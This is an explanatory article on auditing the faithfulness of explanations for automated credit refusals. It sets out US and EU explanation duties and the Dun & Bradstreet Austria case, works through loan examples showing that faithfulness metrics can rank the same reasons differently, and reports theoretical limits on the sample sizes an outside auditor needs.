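# Can non-specialists audit whether AI explanations are faithful?

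## What must be explained, who checks it, and what "faithful" means

Banks, insurers, employers and public authorities use computer models to make, or help make, decisions about people. Laws in the European Union and the United States require many of them to explain the result to the person it affects. An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what drove the model's output, and researchers have found many explanations that read well but are not faithful. The people who check compliance often come from law, accounting or public supervision and have never trained a model. They may not be able to tell a faithful explanation from one that is only convincing.

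### One refusal and its reasons

A US lender that turns down a loan applicant must send an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons for the refusal. In one hypothetical case, the notice lists two reasons, a past delinquency (a late payment) and too many recent inquiries (requests by other lenders to see the applicant's file). The file also shows a short credit history and high utilization, meaning the applicant has used most of their available credit.

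This example and the numbers below come from *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). The model's score is the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of repayment. The lender refuses when the score is too high. Delinquency adds 3 to the score and inquiries add 2.5. A short history or high utilization alone adds nothing, but the two together add 4.

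The stated reasons are true in the sense that both factors pushed the score up. But correcting the utilization figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If a clerk had entered that figure wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

To call the notice accurate, an auditor would need facts it does not contain. The auditor would need to know which inputs the model used, since a factor that never reached the model cannot be a reason. The auditor would also need some knowledge of how the score moves when inputs change, alone and in combination, because here the lender left out the two factors in the file that would each move the score most on their own. "Too many" inquiries implies a comparison, so the auditor would need to know with whom the lender compared the applicant. Finally, the auditor would need to know whether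 the calculation the company explains is the one that produced the refusal, a question that mattered in a real case in Vienna.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

By Shanklin and colleagues' definition, an explanation is faithful to the degree that it gives a true account of how the model handled one specific input. The test is therefore whether the explanation matches the model, not whether it matches the facts about the applicant or good lending practice. If an applicant is refused because a credit bureau put a stranger's late payment in their file, a notice that lists delinquency is faithful even though the refusal is wrong. If a model lowers applicants' scores because of their postcode, only a notice that lists the postcode is faithful, however bad that looks for the lender.

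The definition also concerns one case at a time. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives the example of a model that puts half its weight on income across all applicants but refuses one applicant because of credit history. "We mostly look at income" would be a false explanation of that refusal, even though it summarizes the model fairly. Even for a single case, the definition is loose enough that researchers have turned it into formulas that can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

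*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. People easily confuse the two, because readers who find an explanation convincing tend to feel they have learned something about the model.

Suppose two lenders send identical refusal notices listing delinquency and credit inquiries. At the first lender, those factors caused the refusal. At the second, the applicant's neighbourhood caused it, and software filled in two common reasons. A reader would be equally satisfied with both notices, because satisfaction depends on the text and on what the reader already believes about lending, not on how the model reached its decision. Satisfaction is therefore evidence only that an explanation is plausible.

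A reader's confidence that a sensible-sounding reason is true rests on what they already believed about lenders, namely that sensible ones mostly build sensible models. That confidence may be justified in general, but it fails in the cases that matter most. Shanklin and colleagues trace the US notice duty partly to a wish to deter discrimination, since a creditor who must state the real grounds of a refusal is less likely to refuse on grounds the law forbids. A creditor who discriminates anyway can send an innocuous reason instead, and that unfaithful notice will read much better than a faithful one would have.

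### The explanations that reach an auditor

Some models need no separate explanation method. Górski's example is logistic regression, which turns age, income and debts into a score through a formula that a trained person can follow. For more complex models, companies usually rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the decision.

The most common kind of explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output. SHAP, the best-known method, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among partners. To explain why a lender refused an applicant, for example, SHAP can start from a reference case such as an approved applicant. It changes the inputs one at a time to the refused applicant's values and records how much the score moves with each change. It then averages each input's effects over every possible order of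 changes.

Applying the rule to the refused loan means averaging over the 24 orders in which its four factors can be switched. Utilization adds 4 in the 12 orders where it comes after credit history and nothing in the other 12, so its average is 2. Credit history also averages 2. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5 in every order. The four averages add up to 9.5, the whole gap between the applicant and the reference case. A notice with room for two reasons lists the two largest, delinquency and inquiries. Nobody has lied or miscalculated, but the lender has split the joint effect of utilization and credit history equally between them, and each half is too small to make the list.

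The reasons in a notice also depend on the reference case. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure of this type that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing notices. Its worked example uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each input, as the reference. The official commentary on the US rule instead gives applicants at or slightly above the passing score as an example of a benchmark. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the passing score, which the bank's procedure would allow, because the notice should show people where they fell short of approval. An auditor who sees only the finished notice cannot tell which reference the lender chose.

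LIME, another popular method, produces the same kind of numbers differently. It makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the closest copies most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. They describe the sum itself, so they are faithful to the model only to the extent that the sum behaves like the model on files similar to this applicant's.

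A counterfactual statement, such as "with this income you would have been accepted", describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Górski points out that such a statement can be true but useless, since applicants can't act on being told that someone younger would have got the loan, whereas cancelling a few credit cards is at least possible. Counterfactuals are also rarely unique, so the lender can choose which true statement to give. Suppose that the applicant in the example needed a score 3.5 points lower. Either lower utilization or a longer credit history would have been enough alone, while a clean payment record would have been enough only without the recent inquiries.

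A counterfactual statement makes a definite prediction. An auditor with query access, who can run the model on inputs of their choosing, can test that prediction by changing the one figure and seeing whether the answer flips.

Language models offer a newer kind of explanation, called a chain of thought. If a lender has a model assess an application, the model may write several paragraphs about the income, debts and payment record before it makes a recommendation. It generates this text word by word, just as it generates the recommendation, and nothing in that process checks the text against the computation that determines the answer. The text may still be accurate, but that has to be tested by experiment. Its form, however, suits an auditor's habits. Górski reports that lawyers did not know what to make of passages that an attribution method had highlighted, because they are used to facts,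 evidence and chains of argument. A chain of thought looks like a chain of argument, which probably makes it the easiest of these explanations to read and to trust too soon.

### What the law requires

Four legal texts set most of the requirements for explaining credit decisions. They differ on whether an explanation has to be accurate or only clear.

| Legal text | Who must explain | What the person must get | Must it be accurate? | Applies |
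|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever controls the data processing | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" | Yes, on the Court of Justice's reading | Since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses a high-risk system | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements | No express wording | From 2 August 2026 on paper; high-risk classification from 2 December 2027 |
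| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The creditor | A "clear and comprehensible explanation" | No express wording | From 20 November 2026, through national laws |
| US Regulation B, with its official interpretation | The creditor | The principal reasons for the refusal | Yes, expressly | In force |

The European case law centres on a dispute over a phone contract worth 10 euros a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk by automated means. The agency sent CK a score that showed very good credit standing and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Vienna court that later heard the case saw clear signs that this information was contrary to the facts, because the profile behind the refusal had given the opposite result.

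That court decided that only an expert could determine what the agency still had to tell CK. The expert said the agency had to disclose the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. For CK to be able to check any of this, the agency would also have to hand over a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court whether information counts as "meaningful" only if the recipient can establish that it is accurate.

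In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. This wording makes faithfulness a legal requirement, because even a clear account of some other procedure would not satisfy it. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so a bare formula or a description of every step is not enough. The court suggested that a counterfactual could be enough, telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. It added that the agency must explain the gap between the good score it reported and the bad one behind the refusal.

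The Court did not adopt the Vienna court's test of verifiability. It noted that people can check their own personal data under another part of Article 15. That can help them find a wrong entry, but not a wrong account of the logic. Where a company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. This case-by-case weighing overrides Austria's rule that trade secrets normally defeat the request. CK therefore has a right to a true explanation but, if the agency can show a trade secret, quite possibly no way to test it. Testing it would then fall to an authority or a judge, and the judge in this case had needed an expert.

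Article 86 of the AI Act is not limited to credit. It applies to decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and rely on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, with some exceptions. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" but has no wording equivalent to "actually applied". A court might well read that requirement into the article, as the Court of Justice did with "meaningful" in the GDPR, but no one can count on that yet.

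In the summer of 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the main high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. The regulation neither postpones nor rewords Article 86, so formally that article has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right it grants covers only decisions that rely on a high-risk system, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those that now start in December 2027. On the most natural reading, the right therefore covers few, if any, decisions before then. Systems already in use by that date stay outside the Act until their design changes significantly, so a bank with an old scoring model could remain exempt for years. Existing systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

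Górski argues that Article 86 is irrelevant to credit anyway. Under its third paragraph, the article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, and the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the recast Consumer Credit Directive, provides it in Article 18(8). A consumer whose creditworthiness a lender assesses with automated processing can demand a clear and comprehensible explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. Article 18(3) requires the information about income and expenses used in the assessment to be accurate, but Article 18 does not expressly require the same of the explanation. A lender that also falls under GDPR Article 15 must still meet the Court's standard for explanations under that article.

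These rules are only weeks old. They have applied in Austria since 20 November 2026 under a new consumer credit act, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), a statement by the Handelsverband, the country's retail federation. Verbraucherzentrale NRW's consumer advice page *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026* gives the same date for Germany. Spain was late, and on 2 October the news site Qué! reported in *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026) that Brussels had given the country two months to adopt the rules.

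The American rule has the plainest wording. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and its official interpretation, quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, requires that the reasons a creditor gives "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the creditor uses a scoring system, the reasons may relate only to factors it scored and must include every factor that was a principal reason. The creditor does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it may choose its own method for selecting the reasons. The rule does not define "principal", so it is hard to tell whether the notice in the loan example complies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for the rule, withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 and removed a separate discrimination test from Regulation B in 2026, but creditors must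 still give accurate reasons.

Górski doubts that consumers need an accurate account of the model. A judge has to set out facts, rules and an argument that others can attack, but doesn't have to report which neurons fired or every passing thought during the hearing. On this view, lenders should give consumers the same kind of justification, and a table of weights is no substitute. This is persuasive about what consumers can use, but it is not an adequate standard for auditors. A higher court can test a judge's reasons by deciding the case again on those reasons. A loan applicant can't do that with a lender's letter, and if the lender in fact refused because of ethnicity, a well-argued letter would help to hide the offence. An audit meant to catch forbidden reasons therefore needs a faithful account of the decision, which Górski's justification could supplement but not replace.

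### Who does the checking

The first to check are usually internal auditors, employees who test whether a company's controls work and who report to its board or audit committee instead of to the department that built the model. Outside firms, including the large accounting networks and smaller specialist consultancies, do similar work under contract for a client that chooses and pays them. The AI Act adds no compulsory outside examination before launch for credit scoring. According to the 2026 regulation, the system of designated assessment bodies currently concerns only biometrics among the Annex III uses.

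Supervisors are public bodies with legal powers. In CK's case, the Austrian data protection authority was the first to order disclosure, and the GDPR entitles such authorities to all the information they need for their tasks. The AI Act assigns enforcement to national market surveillance authorities, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found in 2026 that several member states had not yet appointed theirs. The European Commission's AI Office supervises certain systems built on general-purpose models. It can order companies to give it access to their systems and explain them, and can appoint independent experts and auditors to help.

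A *non-specialist auditor* is anyone in these roles whose job is to check compliance and who has no training in machine-learning research. Such a person can draw a sample of refused loans, trace each notice back to the lender's records, and identify and demand missing documents. Judging whether a 75th-percentile profile was a fair reference, or whether LIME's stand-in behaves like the model it replaces, takes a different skill, and most professional auditing qualifications were developed for other problems. The term describes individuals better than institutions, since a supervisory authority may employ a few data scientists while the examiner who signs the file is a lawyer.

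Access varies as much as training does. The applicant has only the letter, while an internal auditor can often ask a colleague to rerun the model with one figure changed. An outside firm gets what its contract allows, and a supervisor gets what the statute allows and its staff think to request.

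## Faithfulness metrics and why they disagree

To test whether an explanation matches a model, researchers change the model's inputs, run it again and compare the result with what the explanation implied. This approach suits models that take a fixed list of inputs, such as the fields of a loan application, because a tester can change one field and leave the others alone. A faithfulness metric is a formula that turns the comparison into a score. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, count nine such metrics in a single software toolkit, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes the measures in use as not equivalent. An auditor shown a good faithfulness score therefore has to ask which formula produced it.

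### The formulas

Two of the best-known metrics come from research on text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, wanted to know whether the words picked out as grounds for a model's answer had really influenced that answer. Write s(x) for the score that the model gives its answer on input x, and R for the inputs that the explanation names. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score when the tester takes the named inputs away:

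comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

A high value is good. The metric rewards an explanation for naming inputs that the score depends on, given everything else in the file. Sufficiency is the drop when the tester keeps the named inputs and takes everything else away:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A low value is good here because it means the named inputs nearly reproduce the score by themselves. DeYoung and colleagues called the right way to measure faithfulness an open question and didn't claim these were the best possible measures.

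Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, scores feature attributions. Write φ for the list of numbers that the explanation assigns to the inputs, and I for a change that the tester makes to them. The product φ·I is the change in score that the explanation predicts, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

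infidelity = average over I of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

A perfect score is zero, which means the numbers correctly predict how the model responds to the changes tested. The formula doesn't specify which changes to try, so the tester has to choose them.

Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, are a way of producing such numbers, not of scoring them. For input i among n inputs, the value is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [s(S and i) − s(S)]

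The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs. The last bracket is what input i adds to S, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

All of these formulas involve removing inputs. A tester can delete a word from a sentence, but a credit model needs a value in every field, so the tester has to replace the original value with another one. This is easy for yes-or-no flags, which can be set to "no".

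### One refusal, scored several ways

Suppose a lender's model calculates the probability of refusal from three adverse flags, for debt, short credit history and postcode. An applicant with all three flags scores 0.90. Removing only the debt flag lowers the score to 0.85, removing only the history flag lowers it to 0.80, and removing only the postcode flag lowers it to 0.60. With one flag alone, the score is 0.55 for debt, 0.30 for history and 0.35 for postcode. With no flags it is 0.10. These eight scores describe the model completely for this applicant, so nothing needs to be estimated.

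The lender can give only one reason. Naming debt scores 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 on comprehensiveness and 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 on sufficiency. Naming postcode scores 0.30 on comprehensiveness and 0.55 on sufficiency.

| Measure | Debt | Short history | Postcode | Leading reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Postcode |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.55 | Debt |
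| Shapley value | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.32 | Postcode, narrowly |
| Numbers with zero infidelity, removing one flag at a time | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Postcode |
| Numbers with zero infidelity, removing two flags at a time | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Debt |

Comprehensiveness ranks postcode first because removing that flag lowers the probability by a third, more than removing any other. Sufficiency ranks debt first because debt on its own produces a higher probability than any other flag on its own. The rankings differ because the effect of debt depends on which other flags are in the file. Debt adds 0.45 to the probability for an empty file but only 0.05 when the other two flags are present, since those two already bring it to 0.85. If every flag added a fixed amount regardless of the others, the two metrics would always agree, because the flag that scored highest alone would also be the one whose removal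 lowered the probability most.

The Shapley value of postcode is its average contribution over the six orders in which the flags can be added. Postcode adds 0.25 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.25 when it follows debt alone, 0.55 when it follows history alone, and 0.30 in the two orders where it comes last, for an average of about 0.32. The Shapley values of debt and history are 0.29 and 0.19, and the three values add up to 0.80, the full difference between 0.10 and 0.90.

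Infidelity doesn't resolve the disagreement either, because the explanation that scores best depends on which inputs the tester removes. If the tester removes one flag at a time, the numbers that predict every drop perfectly are 0.05 for debt, 0.10 for short history and 0.30 for postcode. If the tester removes two at a time, they are 0.40, 0.15 and 0.20, so debt counts for twice as much as postcode. If the only test is to remove all three at once, any numbers that add up to 0.80 score perfectly, even a list that puts all 0.80 on short history. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that one-at-a-time effects are the best possible explanation when inputs are removed singly, and that Shapley values are the best under a particular weighting over groups of inputs.

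Whoever chooses the faithfulness metric can therefore choose which reason the notice gives. A lender might well want to leave postcode off the notice, since it can be a proxy for ethnicity. It could adopt sufficiency as its metric, give debt as the reason, and report that no other single reason scores better, without anything in the notice or the score being false.

The number of reasons matters too. If the notice can give two, the best pair on sufficiency is history and postcode, at 0.05, so debt, previously first, is left out. The best pair on comprehensiveness is debt and postcode, at 0.60. But debt and history score 0.55, so a lender that set its own pass mark at 0.50 could still send a notice that omits the postcode.

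Sufficiency also leaves out the lender's cutoff, because it measures only distances between scores. If the lender refuses everyone who scores above 0.70, removing the postcode flag is the only single correction that would get this applicant approved. An applicant with only the debt flag would score 0.55 and get the loan. Debt was therefore neither necessary for the refusal nor enough to cause it, but sufficiency still ranks it above postcode.

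### A proof, and how often it matters

Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can each reverse the rankings of the other two. They construct a model with four on-off inputs that scores 20 when all four are on. Switching off just one input lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 points, depending on the input. They compare three attributions, each giving its highest numbers to a different pair of inputs.

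| Inputs ranked highest | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric ranks a different explanation first. Inputs 3 and 4 appear unimportant when a tester switches off only one of them, because either can substitute for the other, but switching off both lowers the score by 19 of its 20 points. Switching an input on never lowers the model's score. Credit specialists often ask for that property, so a lender could build a model to good professional standards and still find that the metrics disagree in this way.

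The proof shows that reversals can happen, but not that they are common. The best evidence here on how common they are comes from *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at the US bank Capital One. They explained models of five spreadsheet-style datasets, of the kind lenders use, with three attribution methods, each with four different reference points. They ranked the explanations by three faithfulness metrics and found little consensus among the rankings. Even a single metric could give conflicting rankings. One metric, the prediction gap, disturbs the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the output moves. On one dataset, three different reference points took first place in turn as the researchers disturbed more inputs.

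An auditor can't easily resolve disagreements between metrics by generating several explanations and taking the majority view. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods also often disagree.

### What every metric has to choose

Shanklin and colleagues offer an account of where the disagreement comes from. In their analysis, any metric of this type has to fix three things:

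- the comparisons, meaning which altered files the tester runs through the model
- the assessment, meaning what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour
- the aggregation, meaning how the tester combines the results into one score

They rewrite eight published metrics in these terms without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Comprehensiveness uses one altered file with the named inputs removed, and a large drop in the score favours the explanation. Sufficiency uses one with only the named inputs left, and a high remaining score favours the explanation. Infidelity uses many files and averages the accuracy of the forecasts.

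Shanklin and colleagues argue that comprehensiveness and sufficiency test different readings of what an explanation claims. "We refused you because of debt" could mean that the score depended on debt, which comprehensiveness tests, or that debt was enough to support the score, which sufficiency tests. Requiring an explanation to be accurate doesn't settle which reading to test, because it leaves open what the explanation claims. They conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement that is incompletely specified, and that the setting in which people use the explanation has to supply the rest.

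All eight metrics judge faithfulness by how the model's scores respond when inputs change. This makes it hard to attribute their disagreement to researchers holding incompatible concepts of faithfulness, as people do of fairness. The loan example is also strong evidence against explaining the disagreement fully as error in measuring a single quantity. Its eight scores are exact and complete, yet comprehensiveness and sufficiency still give opposite answers.

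### The Wells Fargo procedure

Shanklin and colleagues test their account on the Wells Fargo procedure for writing refusal notices. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proposed the procedure, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure uses the Shapley formula to divide the log-odds gap between a refused applicant and an approved reference profile among the factors in the decision. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons on the notice.

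Shanklin and colleagues show that the procedure for producing explanations also contains a faithfulness metric. The metric is the correlation, across groups of factors, between how far the applicant's score drops when a group switches to the reference values and how many of the notice's reasons are in that group. Choosing the factors with the largest shares always gives the notice with the highest correlation. An auditor who checks such a notice with this metric and the same reference will therefore always find that it gets the best possible score.

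The law gives more guidance on the reference profile than on any other choice. In the bank's worked example, the lender refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 25%. One applicant is at 29.4%, and the reference profile is at 1.6%. The gap between them is 3.24 in log-odds, of which the age of the applicant's credit accounts for 1.93 and recent credit inquiries for 1.01. But the applicant missed the cutoff by about 0.22 on the same scale. About 93% of the gap being divided up therefore lies between a bare pass and an excellent record, so the reasons mostly explain why this person is not an excellent applicant.

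This strengthens Shanklin and colleagues' argument for a reference near the passing score, since a refusal notice is meant to explain why the lender said no instead of yes. But the official commentary on Regulation B also gives the average of all applicants as an example benchmark, so the law supports their choice but doesn't require it.

Even a lender that accepts the argument can still choose which narrowly approved applicants to use for comparison. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026), co-written by one of the researchers behind the Wells Fargo procedure, tested two options on simulated credit applications. It compared refused applicants with either a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed or only those whose files the model treated most like the applicant's. Switching between these groups changed the leading reason for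 32% of refusals, while replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula behind the simulation changed it for only about 7%. In this simulation, the choice of comparison group mattered far more than the model's accuracy, though the percentages may not carry over to a real lender.

One applicant in the simulation had a seriously late payment and was using 53% of the available credit on cards and similar accounts. In the comparison with the broad sample, late payments contributed 1.87 to a gap of 1.76, and credit use contributed slightly less than zero. (One factor's contribution can exceed the whole gap when other factors count in the applicant's favour.) The similar applicants all had late payments too, but on average they were using only 27% of their credit. In the comparison with them, the contribution from late payments fell to 0.61 and the contribution from credit use rose to 1.14.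 Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the swing was so large. Both comparison groups are right at the passing score, and Regulation B's example doesn't distinguish between them.

Grouping related inputs can also change the notice. Nair and colleagues recommend treating closely related inputs as one factor, partly because mixing one person's values with another's can produce files unlike any real applicant's, and the model is unreliable on such files. Their second example of a refusal includes three separate measures of late payment. When each input is counted separately, two of these measures have the largest shares, at 1.85 and 1.71, and the age of the applicant's credit is third at 1.57, so a notice with two reasons would report late payments twice. When the three measures are counted as one factor, the notice lists late payments and credit age.

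There is no settled way to treat joint effects. In the loan refused over delinquency and inquiries, the Shapley rule split the joint effect of high utilization and a short history equally between them, which kept both off the notice. Shanklin and colleagues see a case for splitting it, since counting the whole effect towards both factors would count it twice. But Regulation B requires principal reasons rather than shares of responsibility, and notices are partly meant to help people find errors and improve their applications. That favours naming the factor whose correction would help most.

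Ranking factors by their individual effect isn't a general solution either. Suppose a lender adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and an applicant has both. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so testing the factors one at a time attributes the penalty to neither, even though the two of them caused it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using the Shapley ranking needs to justify it, but they don't supply a replacement. They also leave two parts of the procedure's implied metric, the assessment and the aggregation, to future work. In their case study, the setting therefore justifies one choice fairly well but leaves others undecided, so an auditor doesn't yet have a complete procedure to follow.

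### The harsher view

Other researchers have concluded that current metrics are not reliable enough for real use. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested four of them, including infidelity, on decision trees. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple questions about its inputs, so anyone can see which inputs it used. The researchers trained trees on synthetic images, derived what they regarded as perfect explanations, and checked whether the metrics gave them perfect scores. None did, and the best was off by 30%.

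That result is less damaging for credit models than it sounds. The images had more than 16,000 pixels each, and the trees treated every pixel as a separate input, whereas a loan file may have a few dozen fields. The "perfect" explanations also depended on how the researchers chose to weight the pixels. A tree shows which pixels it checked but not how much each one mattered, so they weighted each pixel by how well the tree's question about it had sorted the training data. The metrics instead measure how far the output moves when a pixel changes. Some of the 30% could come from this mismatch, as Shanklin and colleagues would predict.

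In the Capital One study, Barr and colleagues started with a simple model whose true contributions they knew, then shuffled a growing share of the explanations so that more cases were paired with another case's explanation. Any sensible metric should fall steadily as that share grows, but only one of the three they tried did. The prediction gap went up and down, and in another experiment, with one common type of random disturbance, it ranked random numbers above a real explanation. This was a failure of measurement, because another case's explanation shouldn't score better than the correct one under any interpretation of what an explanation claims.

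Comprehensiveness and sufficiency do rather better on such checks. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan and colleagues (2022) proposed rating each metric by how often it gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. Because no one knows the true explanation of a complex model, they used random explanations as the unfaithful ones. According to *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best on this test. But telling a real explanation from a random one is a weak test. In the loan example, comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree about debt and postcode, and neither is a random answer.

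Each view seems right about a different failure. Context can determine whether a notice should name the factor that made the difference or the one that would have been enough, but it can't fix a metric that fails to detect shuffled explanations. A lender should therefore show that its metric passes a test like the shuffling one on the lender's own kind of data before arguing that the metric suits the purpose.

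### Which choices need a specialist

Some of the decisions inside a metric are technical. Someone has to decide how much random noise to add to a number such as income, how to change a category such as type of employment by a comparable amount, how many altered files are enough for a stable average, and whether those files resemble any real applicant. The software can also require changes to the data. To use a metric built for images, Pereira and colleagues had to reformat each record so that the toolkit would treat its fields as pixels. A non-specialist auditor is unlikely to know whether a step like that distorts the result.

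Such an auditor can still check whether a technical choice matters by asking for the result under two reasonable settings and comparing the leading reasons. In the three-flag example, one such choice is whether to work with probabilities or log-odds. The Shapley values in log-odds are about 1.75 for postcode, 1.50 for debt and 1.15 for history. This is the same order as with probabilities, so the auditor doesn't need to pursue that choice further. If the order had changed, the lender would need to explain why.

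A lawyer or auditor is well placed to make several of the other choices, and probably better placed than the engineer who usually makes them. Deciding what a notice claims means interpreting a legal document. Comprehensiveness is close to the "but for" test of causation that lawyers already use, which asks whether the result would have been different without the factor. An auditor looking for forbidden grounds will usually want that test, and in the loan example it identifies the postcode. The test has a known weakness when two inputs carry similar information. If the model also uses the location of the applicant's bank branch, removing either that or the postcode alone may change very little, as with inputs 3 and 4 in the proof. An auditor who understands discrimination but not machine learning can recognise that both fields reveal the applicant's neighbourhood and ask the lender to remove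 them together.

The comparison group, the number of reasons and which inputs count as a single reason are also largely legal matters. How scores are aggregated is partly a legal matter too, because a lender may report its average score over thousands of notices, but each applicant has a right to accurate reasons. If 950 notices score 0.60 on comprehensiveness and 50 score 0.02, the average is still 0.57, and the 50 may be the refusals in which the postcode mattered. An auditor who regularly samples individual files will see the problem at once and ask for the lowest scores.

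To explain joint effects, a specialist has to find out which factors interact and by how much, and someone who understands the purpose of the notice then has to decide what to tell the applicant about them. The specialist's work grows quickly with the number of factors. Checking one named reason for comprehensiveness takes two runs of the model, while testing every combination of three flags took eight. Testing every combination of twenty factors, which Nair and colleagues regard as about the practical limit of their method, would take more than a million.

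## What theory says an outside auditor can verify

Every faithfulness metric requires someone to run the model on altered files, and many outside auditors can't do that. A consumer group, for example, may have only the decisions and explanations that people received and agreed to share. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) found that how much such an auditor can establish depends mostly on how many people each explanation covers.

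### Pooling decisions and explanations

In their framework, an explanation consists of a region, meaning a set of similar files, and a simple rule that should match the model's decisions there. An example is "we refuse applicants with at least two late payments and under three years of credit history". The Anchors method produces explanations in this form. LIME's weighted sum also fits if it is read as a rule for files close to the applicant's.

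The auditor receives a random sample of cases, each with its decision and explanation, and checks each explanation against the other cases. If one applicant's explanation covers a second applicant's file and predicts a refusal, but the lender approved the second applicant, the explanation has failed once. The *local loss* of an explanation is the share of the people it covers for whom it gets the model's decision wrong. The auditor picks a threshold γ, such as 10%, and counts an explanation as bad if its local loss reaches γ. The auditor's task is to estimate what share of all the explanations are bad.

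This works only if other people in the sample fall inside the same region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore define *locality*, written λ, as the smallest share of the population that any of the explanations covers. They prove that, whatever method the auditor uses, there is some model and some set of explanations with locality λ that will defeat it. The auditor's estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time if the sample contains no more than

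n = 1 / (2592 × ε × λ^(1 − 8ε))

cases. Here ε is the error that the auditor is willing to tolerate, and the constants come from the proof. The theorem assumes that ε is below 1/48, that λ is smaller than ε², and that at least one input varies continuously, as income does. For small ε the exponent is close to 1, so halving the region nearly doubles the number of cases.

They also prove an upper bound, using a simple procedure that does succeed. The auditor splits the sample in two and tests explanations from the first part against people from the second part who fall in their regions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this takes about

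1/ε² + 1/(λγ²ε²)

cases. Large regions therefore make an audit possible, though the guarantee is expensive. With γ at 10%, both tolerances at a tenth and 95% confidence, the procedure needs about 52,000 people inside each region that it checks. If every region covered a tenth of all applicants, that would mean more than half a million cases.

### Why the number explodes

Suppose a region contains only the people who are among the half of the population closest to the applicant on every input, and the inputs are unrelated. Each added input then halves the number of people who can serve as a check, so the region covers about one person in a thousand with 10 inputs, one in a million with 20, and one in a billion with 30.

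Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a harsher example, in which the data lie on three nested spheres and the model gives the middle sphere a different answer from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any explanation that draws a ball around the point and fits a linear rule inside it faces a dilemma. Either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the region, or the region covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. Putting that share into the lower bound, with ε at 1%, gives these figures:

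| Inputs | Largest share of people covered | Sample size at which an audit can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 20,000 | 340 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 8.4 million |
| 30 | 1 in 69 trillion | 207 billion |

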